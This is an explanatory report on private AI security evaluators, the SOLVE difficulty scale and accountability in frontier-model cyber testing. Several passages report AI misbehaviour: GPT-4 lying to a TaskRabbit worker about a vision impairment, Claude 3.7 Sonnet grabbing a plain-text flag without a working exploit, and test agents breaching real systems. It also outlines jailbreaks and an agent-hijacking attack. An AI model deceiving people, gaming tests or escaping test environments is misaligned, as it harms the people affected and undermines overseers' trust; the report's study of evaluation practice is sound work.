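# Private AI Security Evaluators as Standard-Setters: Influence, Payment and Accountability

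## What outside AI security evaluators do and how a private method becomes a norm

Outside AI security evaluators test how well AI models can attack computer systems and how well the models themselves withstand attack. They are separate from the companies that train the models, and include private firms, nonprofits and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers (the companies that train and release AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) publish some of the results alongside new models. Other developers, researchers and governments sometimes adopt the methods too, so a private firm's way of testing can become the usual one before any standards body or legislature has examined it.

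Irregular is an Israeli company that began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). It tests models for developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the title of its press release announcing the $80 million investment, Irregular (2025) said it would "set the security standards" for the most advanced AI.

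METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents, a broader subject than computer security. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge.

### The two kinds of security test

In a capability test, the evaluator finds out what a model could do for an attacker, such as whether it can spot a weakness in a program, write code to exploit it, and move through a network without setting off the monitoring software. In a safeguard test, the evaluator attacks the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, lists techniques such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), long conversations that wear down its refusals, and rewordings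 of requests it has turned down. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* divides Irregular's work in the same way, into testing a model's potential for misuse and testing its resilience to attacks.

These tests need different versions of the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal during a capability test hides the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The UK AI Security Institute therefore asked developers for a "helpful only" version, which does not refuse, as well as the version the public would get (*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, 2024). An evaluator with access to only the public version may well underrate the model's abilities, and testing the "helpful only" version reveals nothing about the safeguards.

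Developers tie both tests to decisions about release. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks set capability thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the developer is supposed to add safeguards and check that they work. A low score on the capability test can spare the developer that work, so the test's design matters a good deal in practice. The test can't distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones if its tasks are so easy that both pass, or so hard that every model fails and looks harmless.

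### Capture-the-flag tests

A common capability test is the capture-the-flag test, which comes from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find it by exploiting weaknesses in that system. The test runs in a test environment, a set of computers and a network that should have no route to real systems unless the test requires one.

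Irregular says it gives the model a goal, a description of the system, instructions for its tools, such as a way to type commands, and a limited number of moves. The flag is a string that nobody could guess, usually random characters, and it may be in a file, in memory or elsewhere. The run counts as a success if the flag appears in the model's commands, the system's replies or the model's output. If the flag is in a file that only the administrator can open, a model that prints it must have got past the restriction, and evaluators can tell this without reading the model's reasoning.

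Irregular uses the format for several kinds of task, including finding and exploiting software flaws, carrying out a task while avoiding detection, and reaching an objective across a simulated network of devices. Scoring a run requires no judgement, but rating a challenge's difficulty does. Irregular sorts its challenges into five levels, from "strawman" to "expert", with the help of SOLVE, its own scale from 0 to 10. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* presents the scale as a framework for judgement rather than an objective score. The finding that a model solved the "hard" challenges therefore combines a measurement with the firm's view of what is hard.

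Evaluators admit that the format has other weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum wants reviewers to check whether such exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles, and Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* acknowledges that competition-style challenges were often unrealistic. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a poor result in one area doesn't show that the model is weak in the others. Models may also have memorised the solutions to public challenges during training. Irregular therefore writes most of its challenges in-house, which is sensible but makes them harder for outsiders to inspect.

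Evaluators have begun to move beyond tests with planted flaws. Models now find previously unknown weaknesses in real software, and Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a test in which models are given real systems and fixed security objectives. Irregular has to estimate the difficulty before each run because nobody knows what route the model will take.

### System cards and the case for outsiders

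The results reach the public mostly through system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call them model cards or model reports. Most developers of the most advanced models publish them, which gives outsiders some view of how the developers test (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). But the developer writes the card and decides what goes into it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that the cards often left out details of method. Some mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

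The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outside evaluators. They can confirm that the developer ran its own tests properly, try different methods to see whether the conclusion holds, or supply skills or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a company full of machine-learning researchers may have few people with professional experience of breaking into networks.

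Critics of the developers focus more on incentives. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues add that a developer has to judge whether its model is safe while also pursuing speed and market position, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. They also cite some evidence that outside testing helps. The British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them.

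Some of these reasons call for different kinds of outsider. An evaluator that confirms a developer's claims has to be independent, or the confirmation is worth little. A specialist who builds a test for the developer's own team needs skill above all, and is in effect an extra member of staff. The same firm can do both jobs, and readers of the system card may have trouble telling which it did.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

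Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Giving a model a series of capture-the-flag challenges is an evaluation in the narrow, everyday sense.

An evaluator may instead review a developer's methods. This can mean rerunning the developer's tests to see whether the numbers match, examining whether the tests measure what the developer claims, or checking whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. Each kind of review misses some problems. For example, a reviewer who reads only a test's design will miss a mistake that appears only when someone runs the test.

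An audit goes further than a test or a review. The auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using the developer's records as well as its models, and gives outsiders some assurance about the result. Suppose a developer declares that its new model is below its threshold for cyber risk. A tester would run its own challenges and report a score. A reviewer would judge whether the developer's test could have caught a dangerous model. An auditor would check whether the developer had done everything its published policy requires before a release, and might interview staff.

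People often use "audit" for all three. In a post from 2024, METR felt it had to explain that it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, although it had tested both. It called that work informal pilots or research collaborations. It had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense still did not exist at the end of 2025, though they did count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. (Three of the paper's many co-authors work at METR.)

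Even a good test supports only a limited conclusion. In 2024, the AI Security Institute thought the science was not developed enough for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

### Formal and de facto standards

A formal standard comes out of an open process, with a named steward that maintains the text and a way for people who object to appeal. The legal scholar Jorge Contreras (2019) quotes the US legal definition of bodies that write such standards, which requires their procedures to have openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. This definition became an issue in the related field of anti-malware testing in 2019, when the US Department of Justice intervened in an antitrust case against AMTSO, a group that writes standards for such tests, because it doubted that the court could simply assume that AMTSO met the definition.

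The distinction is less clear than the statute suggests. Most standards bodies have adopted criteria of this sort, but Contreras (2019) notes in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that the criteria have no generally accepted definition and that each body applies them in its own way.

A de facto standard is a method that people follow because others use it, although no standards body or law has adopted it. *Circular No. A-119* (1998), the White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance to US agencies on standards, lists de facto standards separately from voluntary consensus standards.

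The formal standards process has so far left the details of AI security testing open. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that no prescribed standards for outside assessment existed. NIST, the US standards agency, has outlined a standard for AI testing and plans to hand it over to the ordinary international process, where NIST would have no more say than a typical contributor. But the outline is for a general framework and avoids prescribing particular methods because they are changing too fast. At present, private evaluators often decide how hard a hacking task is or what counts as a pass.

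Their answers can spread by several routes:

- Citation in system cards: a developer reports an outside evaluator's results, as OpenAI did for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, and readers come to expect similar results from others.
- Reuse of a tool: developers or researchers pick up an evaluator's scale or software because it is ready to hand, and Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that leading developers had used its difficulty scale for 18 months.
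- Joint papers: an evaluator publishes with a better-known partner, as Irregular did with Anthropic on protecting models in use and with the research institute RAND on preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
- Government contracts: a public body hires an evaluator for its expertise and may absorb its methods, a possibility that arises with METR's paid technical assistance to the European AI Office.
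- Mention in guidance or law: officials write a method or a type of evaluator into their own texts, as when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government bodies, called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI.

Much of this evidence comes from the evaluators' own publicity. It shows contact with evaluators and use of their methods, but not that anyone feels bound by those methods. The network's guidance endorses outside evaluators in general but does not make any one firm's method a rule. Evaluators can also have influence without being paid by developers. METR's *Careers* credits the nonprofit with helping to propose the safety policies that most major developers have since adopted.

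Early habits can be hard to undo. Brundage and colleagues describe early norms about access, testing and disclosure as a kind of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later require. A developer that dislikes a private method can decline to use it, at least until customers or regulators expect it, but the public has no comparable way to object.

### Conflict of interest and accountability

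An evaluator has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain or lose from a result for reasons unrelated to whether the result is right. The obvious case is client pay, where the assessed organisation chooses and pays its assessor. A conflict is a reason for caution but does not prove that the assessor has distorted a finding. Some evaluators openly defend being paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and sets out a policy for handling the conflicts.

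Turning down fees reduces an evaluator's conflicting incentives but does not remove them, because developers also control access to the models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that the nonprofit is not immune to such conflicts, citing the free model access it receives as one example. An evaluator that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its future models.

An evaluator's accountability depends on whom it answers to, for what, and what sanction it faces if it does badly. A firm under contract answers to its client for the work it agreed to do, and the client can take its business elsewhere. The firm's obligations to everyone else who relies on its results are much less clear. METR ran its early pilots under confidentiality agreements and says it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the developers. Brundage and colleagues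 want an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but in January 2026 they were still recommending that somebody set up an accreditation programme.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) follows a case in which faulty tests by the firm Irregular let models from four developers breach real systems. Irregular contacted its clients in late July 2026, but in August it would not tell Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, whether the developers known by then were the only ones affected. The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, had its own incident that summer, when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. It published an incident report and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*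 (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists the changes it made before resuming most of its work, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run.

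## How outside testers entered system cards, 2023 to early 2025

### ARC Evals and GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card that described a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The team that ran the test, ARC Evals, later became METR. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI committed to "independent auditing of our technologies" but, in the same section, declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method.

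The test was part of a wider recruitment of outsiders. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began looking for outside experts in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to law. These "red teamers" tried to make the model behave badly and reported what they found. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said on the podcast AXRP (*AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024) that OpenAI had approached her team as part of this programme, and that Anthropic had given it early access to Claude in a similar way. Developers tended to ask whether the team could run an evaluation for them, and she answered that it was still working out what evaluations should be but could do a bit as practice.

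Barnes also had ties to OpenAI, where she had worked until the summer of 2022. When she left, she signed a non-disparagement agreement, which she understood to allow true and reasonable criticism. She told AXRP that she had sold all her OpenAI shares by the end of 2023. There is no sign that these ties affected ARC's findings, but a formal scheme would probably have had a rule about them.

ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously, that is, copy itself to new servers, earn the money to pay for them and keep itself running. The test concerned losing control of a model, though some of the tasks involved hacking. ARC connected the model to a simple program that ran the commands it wrote and let it delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces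 on the server it was already using, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task) and had no good way to connect it to the web. Barnes described the team's workarounds for both problems in *Crash Testing GPT-4*. A person acted as the browser, clicking links and describing pages when the model asked. Staff sometimes picked the best of several options the model proposed, or corrected certain mistakes, such as invented facts, to see whether it would succeed without those errors. Even with this help, the model fell short. On phishing, for example, it knew the steps but took them in the wrong order, and would send out a link to a website it had not yet built.

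The system card's best-known example comes from this test. GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The model did deceive the worker, but a person was doing its browsing, so it was less independent than the story suggests.

OpenAI reported that ARC had found the model ineffective at replicating itself, and stated the limits of this finding quite fully. ARC had tested several early versions but not the released version, which could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems. A reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning. These caveats appear deep in the card. In the overview at the front, OpenAI called the evaluation preliminary and concluded that "the current model" was probably not yet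 capable of replicating, but did not mention that ARC had never had the final version.

OpenAI had also contracted cybersecurity experts, whom it did not name in its account of their work. They found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing exploits for those flaws.

### The complaint of 2024

METR's published list of evaluations has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. During that gap Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the developers' safety practices, published *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* on AI Lab Watch. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since, but he wrote that many people in AI safety thought it had continuing access to unreleased models.

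Stein-Perlman, like the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wanted evaluators to get a version of the model without its refusals, and ideally to be able to fine-tune it. He also wanted them to be free to publish, so that the public could hold developers to account. He went through the companies one by one:

- **Google DeepMind** had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro before release with outside groups that it did not name, apparently including UK AISI. The groups got versions that still had their safety training, and could not fine-tune them. DeepMind published high-level results for 1.5 Pro only.
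- **OpenAI** had no current arrangement. In February 2023 it had called independent audits before release important and promised more detail that year, but Stein-Perlman believed that it had added nothing except the fact that METR had tested GPT-4. Its safety policy mentioned audits of its own evaluations by "qualified, independent third-parties", but no outside tests before release.
- **Anthropic** had worked with METR on Claude 2, and said that this had taken significant science and engineering support on its side. It did not explain why. Stein-Perlman could not see how sharing ordinary remote access to a model, with and without its safeguards, could be hard.
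- **Meta and Microsoft** described only red-teaming. Meta had done some on chemical, biological and similar weapons, and Microsoft was still building up its capacity.

He did not accept red-teaming as a substitute. He estimated roughly that a red teamer explores a model freely for about ten hours, while an evaluation team brings tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. The big American developers' voluntary commitments to the White House mentioned only external red-teaming, so a company could meet them without giving an evaluation team access.

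Developers had some reasons to hesitate over giving outside evaluators early access. Stein-Perlman accepted that it makes leaks about products and release dates more likely. One reader of the post recalled an employee of a developer saying that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. This was plausible in 2024, when METR's founder said that METR did not offer a polished service. But the argument for using outside evaluators rested on their independence as well as their skill, and the employee's complaint does not address their independence.

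Barnes largely agreed about the current situation, telling AXRP that METR had very little ability to provide oversight because nobody had to give it access, and that she knew of no organisation in a better position. METR wrote that it was discussing a more formal role with developers, and that taking one on would depend partly on whether governments made access compulsory.

### What has changed since

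Access before release has become much more common. Between August 2024 and April 2025, METR listed six evaluations done in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic, and two evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, done without the company's involvement. The timing varied, and METR's entry for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 30 October 2024, four months after Anthropic released the model.

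Some testers also get far deeper access than ARC had in 2023. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. OpenAI gave the institute a version of the model with some guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made a series of fixes.

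The US institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. When CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, about half of its attempts gave it control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. These examples come from OpenAI, and a company is unlikely to advertise collaborations that went badly, but they show outsiders finding faults that OpenAI had missed.

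System cards also include private firms' tests. The contents page of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, lists "Irregular challenges" under advanced cyber tests. A separate section on third-party testing covers UK AISI and Apollo Research.

Publication practices have changed less. Before its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models and shared the results mainly with government and the companies. That report gives only a selection of combined results. The institute has since published some evaluations of individual models, including one of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

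### Governments start testing

In its first progress report, the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became UK AISI, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests. But when its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI.

The taskforce therefore hired quickly and brought in outside organisations. Its initial partners included ARC Evals and Trail of Bits, a private cybersecurity firm that would study how advanced AI might affect hacking. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. OpenMined, one of the 11, also names the private firms Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific as partners.

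Many of these people already knew the developers well. The head of the Trail of Bits project had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a coding model, at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, ARC's co-founder, had run a team at OpenAI and now sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board. Such ties were hard to avoid when so few people had the skills, and the department's conflict-of-interest policy did cover the taskforce's appointments. But the taskforce, which was the government's neutral third party and expected its evaluations to "help set a standard for the world", learned how to do them partly from people the developers had trained or chosen.

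The taskforce relied on promises for its access to models, and reported that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving it "deep model access". UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. It is unclear how firm the companies' promises were. AI Lab Watch suspected that official reports of a commitment to pre-release access were mistaken, because the session on safety testing at the UK's 2023 AI summit had produced no specific commitments.

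In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

The British and American institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff tried their evaluations on practice tasks, fixed the problems they found in the prompts and test environments, and then ran the full set. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published a technical report the following month. They warned that users would probably find ways to get more out of the model, since testers had only limited time with it.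 The UK's AI Security Institute estimated at the time that a quick automated round took one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that its most thorough tests could take several weeks.

The institutes declined to say whether the model was safe to release, and the British institute withheld its findings on biology. The American institute relied heavily on tests that others had written, such as Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for biology, while the British institute also had tasks of its own. Borrowing tests made sense for a new institute with little time, but it also meant that outside researchers' choices about what to test became part of an official evaluation.

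Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* credits both institutes with the joint test and METR with an independent assessment. The institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together before its December release, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records.

### Scale AI and the US institute

In early 2025 Scale AI announced that its research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab, would develop new evaluations jointly with the US institute. A developer could have Scale test its model once and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale gave mathematics, reasoning and coding as example subjects, so this was not a security scheme. But the institute planned to use the data to inform standards and policies, which gave a private company's tests a fairly direct route into government.

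Scale also sold services to AI developers, including training data, so it had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it might test. If a firm supplies training data and also helps write the tests, some of the data may resemble the test questions, and its customers' scores may rise without any gain in ability. There is no evidence that Scale favoured a customer or let test material into its data. But Scale did not explain in its announcement how it would keep the two businesses apart or who would pay for the tests.

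Scale AI defended the arrangement on practical grounds, arguing that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and probably still wouldn't meet demand. Developers of any size could come to Scale, while the government concentrated on creating the benchmarks. Britain's experience in 2023 offers some support for this argument, and an institute that helps write a test at least knows what is in it. The weaker part of the plan was letting developers decide whether to share their results. Companies with bad scores could keep them private, and the institute would then be basing its standards on a sample skewed toward good scores.

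Nobody had set out what qualified Scale, or any other outside tester, to do the work. OpenAI had invited ARC, the British government had created its own institute, and the American institute had chosen Scale. OpenAI came closest to publishing criteria when it explained that it picked red teamers for their research or experience in a risk area, which it admitted favoured people with ties to English-speaking Western countries.

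The field was also small. AI Lab Watch named METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research as examples of independent organisations that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and adding the US institute and Scale makes that list only slightly longer. All of them needed developers' consent to access a model before its release, and neither the British nor the American government had required developers to give it.

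## SOLVE: a private firm's difficulty scale comes into use in 2025

Capture-the-flag challenges range from beginners' exercises to problems most professionals cannot solve, so the number a model solves means little unless readers know how hard they were. In February 2025 Irregular published SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), a scale for grading the difficulty of these challenges that it had already been using in-house. Irregular wanted to be able to report that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve those at level 7. Anthropic was using the scale in a system card about two weeks later, according to the dates in Irregular's *Publications*.

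### How SOLVE produces a score

Irregular breaks the work of solving a challenge into three steps: reading the code, finding the flaw, and writing an exploit (the program or input that takes advantage of the flaw). A scorer who already knows the intended solution rates each step, and also rates the specialist knowledge required. The questions are:

- **Code analysis:** how readable and how long the code is, how hard it is to follow, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
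- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the flaw is, how many types of flaw the challenge includes, and whether the flaw sits in one function or arises from several programs interacting.
- **Exploit development:** how complicated the core of the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how much extra code the solver must write to deliver it.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much the solver must know about a special field, such as cryptography, beyond what any security researcher would know.

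One set of formulas turns these ratings into a score from 0 to 10 for each of the four components. Another formula, which Irregular calls a variation on a "smooth maximum", combines the four scores into a final score close to the highest of them.

Irregular printed a formula of this type in 2026 for SOLVE+, an extension of the scale to whole hacking operations. In an earlier notice Irregular had said that SOLVE+ combined scores in the same way as the original. For SOLVE's four components, the printed formula would be

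$$\text{score} = \ln\left(e^{a} + e^{v} + e^{x} + e^{k} - 3\right)$$

where $a$, $v$, $x$ and $k$ are the scores for code analysis, vulnerability discovery, exploit development and expert knowledge. Subtracting 3 ensures that a challenge with four zeros scores zero. The original probably differs a little at the top, because this formula can give results above 10 and SOLVE scores stop there.

In an invented challenge, the model gets the source code of a small booking website and has to read a file it shouldn't be able to open. The code is short and clear, so the scorer gives the challenge a 3 for code analysis. The flaw arises only when two parts of the site interact, so vulnerability discovery gets a 5. Exploit development gets a 4 and expert knowledge a 2. The formula gives 5.4, while a simple average would be 3.5.

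Irregular divides the scale into four bands. Easy challenges (0.0–3.9) should be manageable for a newcomer to security research, Medium ones (4.0–6.9) for an experienced researcher and Hard ones (7.0–8.9) for an expert. Expert challenges (9.0–10.0) usually need the top skills in the field. The booking website therefore falls in the Medium band, though averaging would have put it in the Easy band.

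Favouring the highest score makes sense because one very hard step makes a challenge hard, however easy the others are. Irregular also treats each point on the scale as a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, which averaging would ignore. But under the formula, a challenge that scores 6 (Medium) on all four components gets an overall score of 7.4 (Hard). Irregular admits that some of its formulas are too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

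The published version also covers less than the name suggests. It applies to challenges where the solver can see the code and leaves out simulated attacks on networks. It can't grade a search for a flaw that nobody has found yet, because the scorer has to know what the flaw is.

### How well the scores match real difficulty

The main alternative to judging a challenge's difficulty is to watch people attempt it. Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, uses the time the first team took to solve each one. Irregular argues that this is expensive for new challenges, because someone has to hold a competition, and that times from different competitions are hard to compare. A team may also put off a challenge because it is worth few points or because it is the middle of the night where they live.

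Irregular checked its scores against one competition, DownUnderCTF 2023, in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Across the 16 challenges it scored, SOLVE accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, 72% in the time to the first solve, and 79% in the organisers' difficulty labels (the first two on a logarithmic scale). Those first two measures accounted for 88% of each other's variation, so SOLVE came fairly close to the best result anyone could expect.

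The strong correlation is encouraging for a method that needs no competition, but Irregular picked and scored the 16 challenges itself, and did not say whether its scorers already knew the teams' results. Three of the 16 were clear outliers. The correlation also doesn't show that the boundaries between bands are in the right places, which matters because developers report their results by band.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far scorers agree. Irregular accepts that different experts may give different scores to the same flaw, and that they judge partly by comparing one challenge with another. In the booking website example, a second scorer who gave vulnerability discovery 7 instead of 5 would get a total of 7.1 and call the challenge Hard. Several researchers could measure agreement simply by scoring the same challenges separately and checking how often they chose the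 same band. The 16 competition challenges would be suitable, since Irregular has published its scores for them.

For SOLVE+, Irregular wrote tables that describe what each number means in practice, and it requires a colleague to review the scores before it launches a new test. These steps probably help, but the people who write a test still set its scores, and the reviewer works for the same firm.

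A challenge that is hard for people may also not be equally hard for a model. A SOLVE score describes the solution the challenge's author had in mind, and models sometimes find another. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a challenge in which Claude couldn't get its exploit to work, so it searched the machine's files, found the flag in plain text, and got credit for the challenge without a working exploit.

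### What moving a boundary can do

The firm that sets the scale can change a model's apparent ability by reclassifying challenges. For example, a model might solve 9 of 10 Medium challenges and 2 of 10 Hard ones. If the evaluator later decides that two of the solved Medium challenges are Hard, the model has solved 7 of 8 Medium challenges and 4 of 12 Hard ones. Its success rate on Hard challenges rises from 20% to 33%, although it has still solved the same 11 of 20 challenges.

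Rescoring can also make a model look weaker. If the evaluator had moved only the one Medium challenge that the model failed, the Hard rate would have dropped to 18% (2 of 11). A developer that had promised extra safeguards at a Hard rate of 30% would have to add them after the first change but not after the second.

There is no evidence that Irregular or Anthropic has rescored challenges to get a particular result. An honest scorer could still make either change, and it would noticeably affect the results because each band has so few challenges. Finalizing the scores before the test, as Irregular says SOLVE+ does, is a partial remedy. It prevents anyone from adjusting scores to suit a result, but doesn't correct mistakes in the original scores.

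### SOLVE in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic used SOLVE to describe its cyber challenges for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that May. Irregular says it was the "expert partners" whom Anthropic credited with helping to develop the challenges for Claude 3.7, so the same firm had helped write both the test and the scale. Anthropic added estimates of how long a person would need for a challenge in each band:

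| Band | Human time given for Claude 3.7 | Solved by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human time given for Claude 4 | Solved by Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 3 hours | 13 of 23 | under 1.5 hours | 23 of 29 |
| Medium | 3–5 hours | 4 of 13 | 1.5–4 hours | 5 of 15 |
| Hard | well over 5 hours | not run | well over 4 hours | 3 of 14 |

The results for Opus 4 are the sum of Anthropic's figures for five categories of challenge. The two models faced different sets of challenges, so the table is a poor guide to progress. It does show that the scores for each band stayed the same while the time attached to an Easy challenge halved. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic called the times "very rough" and said they were for one person working alone, not for a practised competition team.

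The scores directly affected how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic used challenges rated 7.0 or above to rule out a higher level of danger. It planned to run them only if the model succeeded at Medium challenges in three categories, including attacks on networks and on programs running on remote servers, or if security experts judged that the model would significantly help unsophisticated attackers. Claude did not do well enough on the Medium challenges, and Anthropic skipped those rated 7.0 or above.

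The first condition depended on very few challenges. Claude failed both Medium network challenges and both Medium remote-server challenges. It had solved five Easy remote-server challenges, so a higher rating for one of those might have satisfied that part of the condition. But it also failed both Easy network challenges, so changing their ratings would have made no difference. (It did succeed at a separate Medium network exercise using software that handled the low-level steps.) Small changes in the scale therefore probably would not have changed the decision not to run harder tests. Still, Anthropic was using SOLVE for network attacks, which Irregular had left out of the published version.

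For Claude 4, SOLVE scores were less closely tied to a decision. Anthropic said its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities, and concluded from the results as a whole that the models were not catastrophically risky in this area. Anthropic could consider a SOLVE score in making that judgement, but it did not have to act on any particular score.

The two companies also reported the Claude 4 results differently. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) referred readers to Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* for the full evaluation. In Irregular's account, Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Anthropic's categories add up to the same numbers solved, but out of 58 attempted. Opus 4's success rate is therefore 65% by Irregular's count and 53% by Anthropic's, and neither document explains the difference.

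Anthropic used SOLVE again for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Most of the model's gains were on Medium and Hard challenges, and it solved almost none of the Expert ones. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events. It also gave considerable weight to other evidence, particularly the model's failure to capture anything of value in five simulated networks. Anthropic had also switched to a stricter measure of success. For Claude 4 it reported whether the model succeeded within 30 attempts, but for Sonnet 4.5 it reported the average success rate on single attempts.

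By February 2026 the challenges had become much less useful for telling strong models apart. Anthropic still listed Easy, Medium and Hard challenges in its account of the cyber tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but did not mention SOLVE. The model solved 45 of the 49 challenges for which Anthropic gave totals. It also solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran, with 30 attempts at each.

There is little evidence that anyone outside Anthropic uses SOLVE. Irregular wrote in early 2025 that Anthropic "and others" had adopted it, but did not name the others. There is no public sign that the British government uses it. The UK's AI Security Institute has its own set of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks.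 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on SOLVE's Expert challenges, but better models may not explain the whole gap, because the institute and Irregular may mean different things by "expert".

### The comparison with CVSS

Irregular modelled SOLVE's bands on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in software. The cut-off points are the same, but the scales measure different things. *Vulnerability Coverage for Secure Configuration* (2020) describes the basic CVSS score as a measure of how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. A dangerous flaw that any beginner could exploit would score high on CVSS and low on SOLVE.

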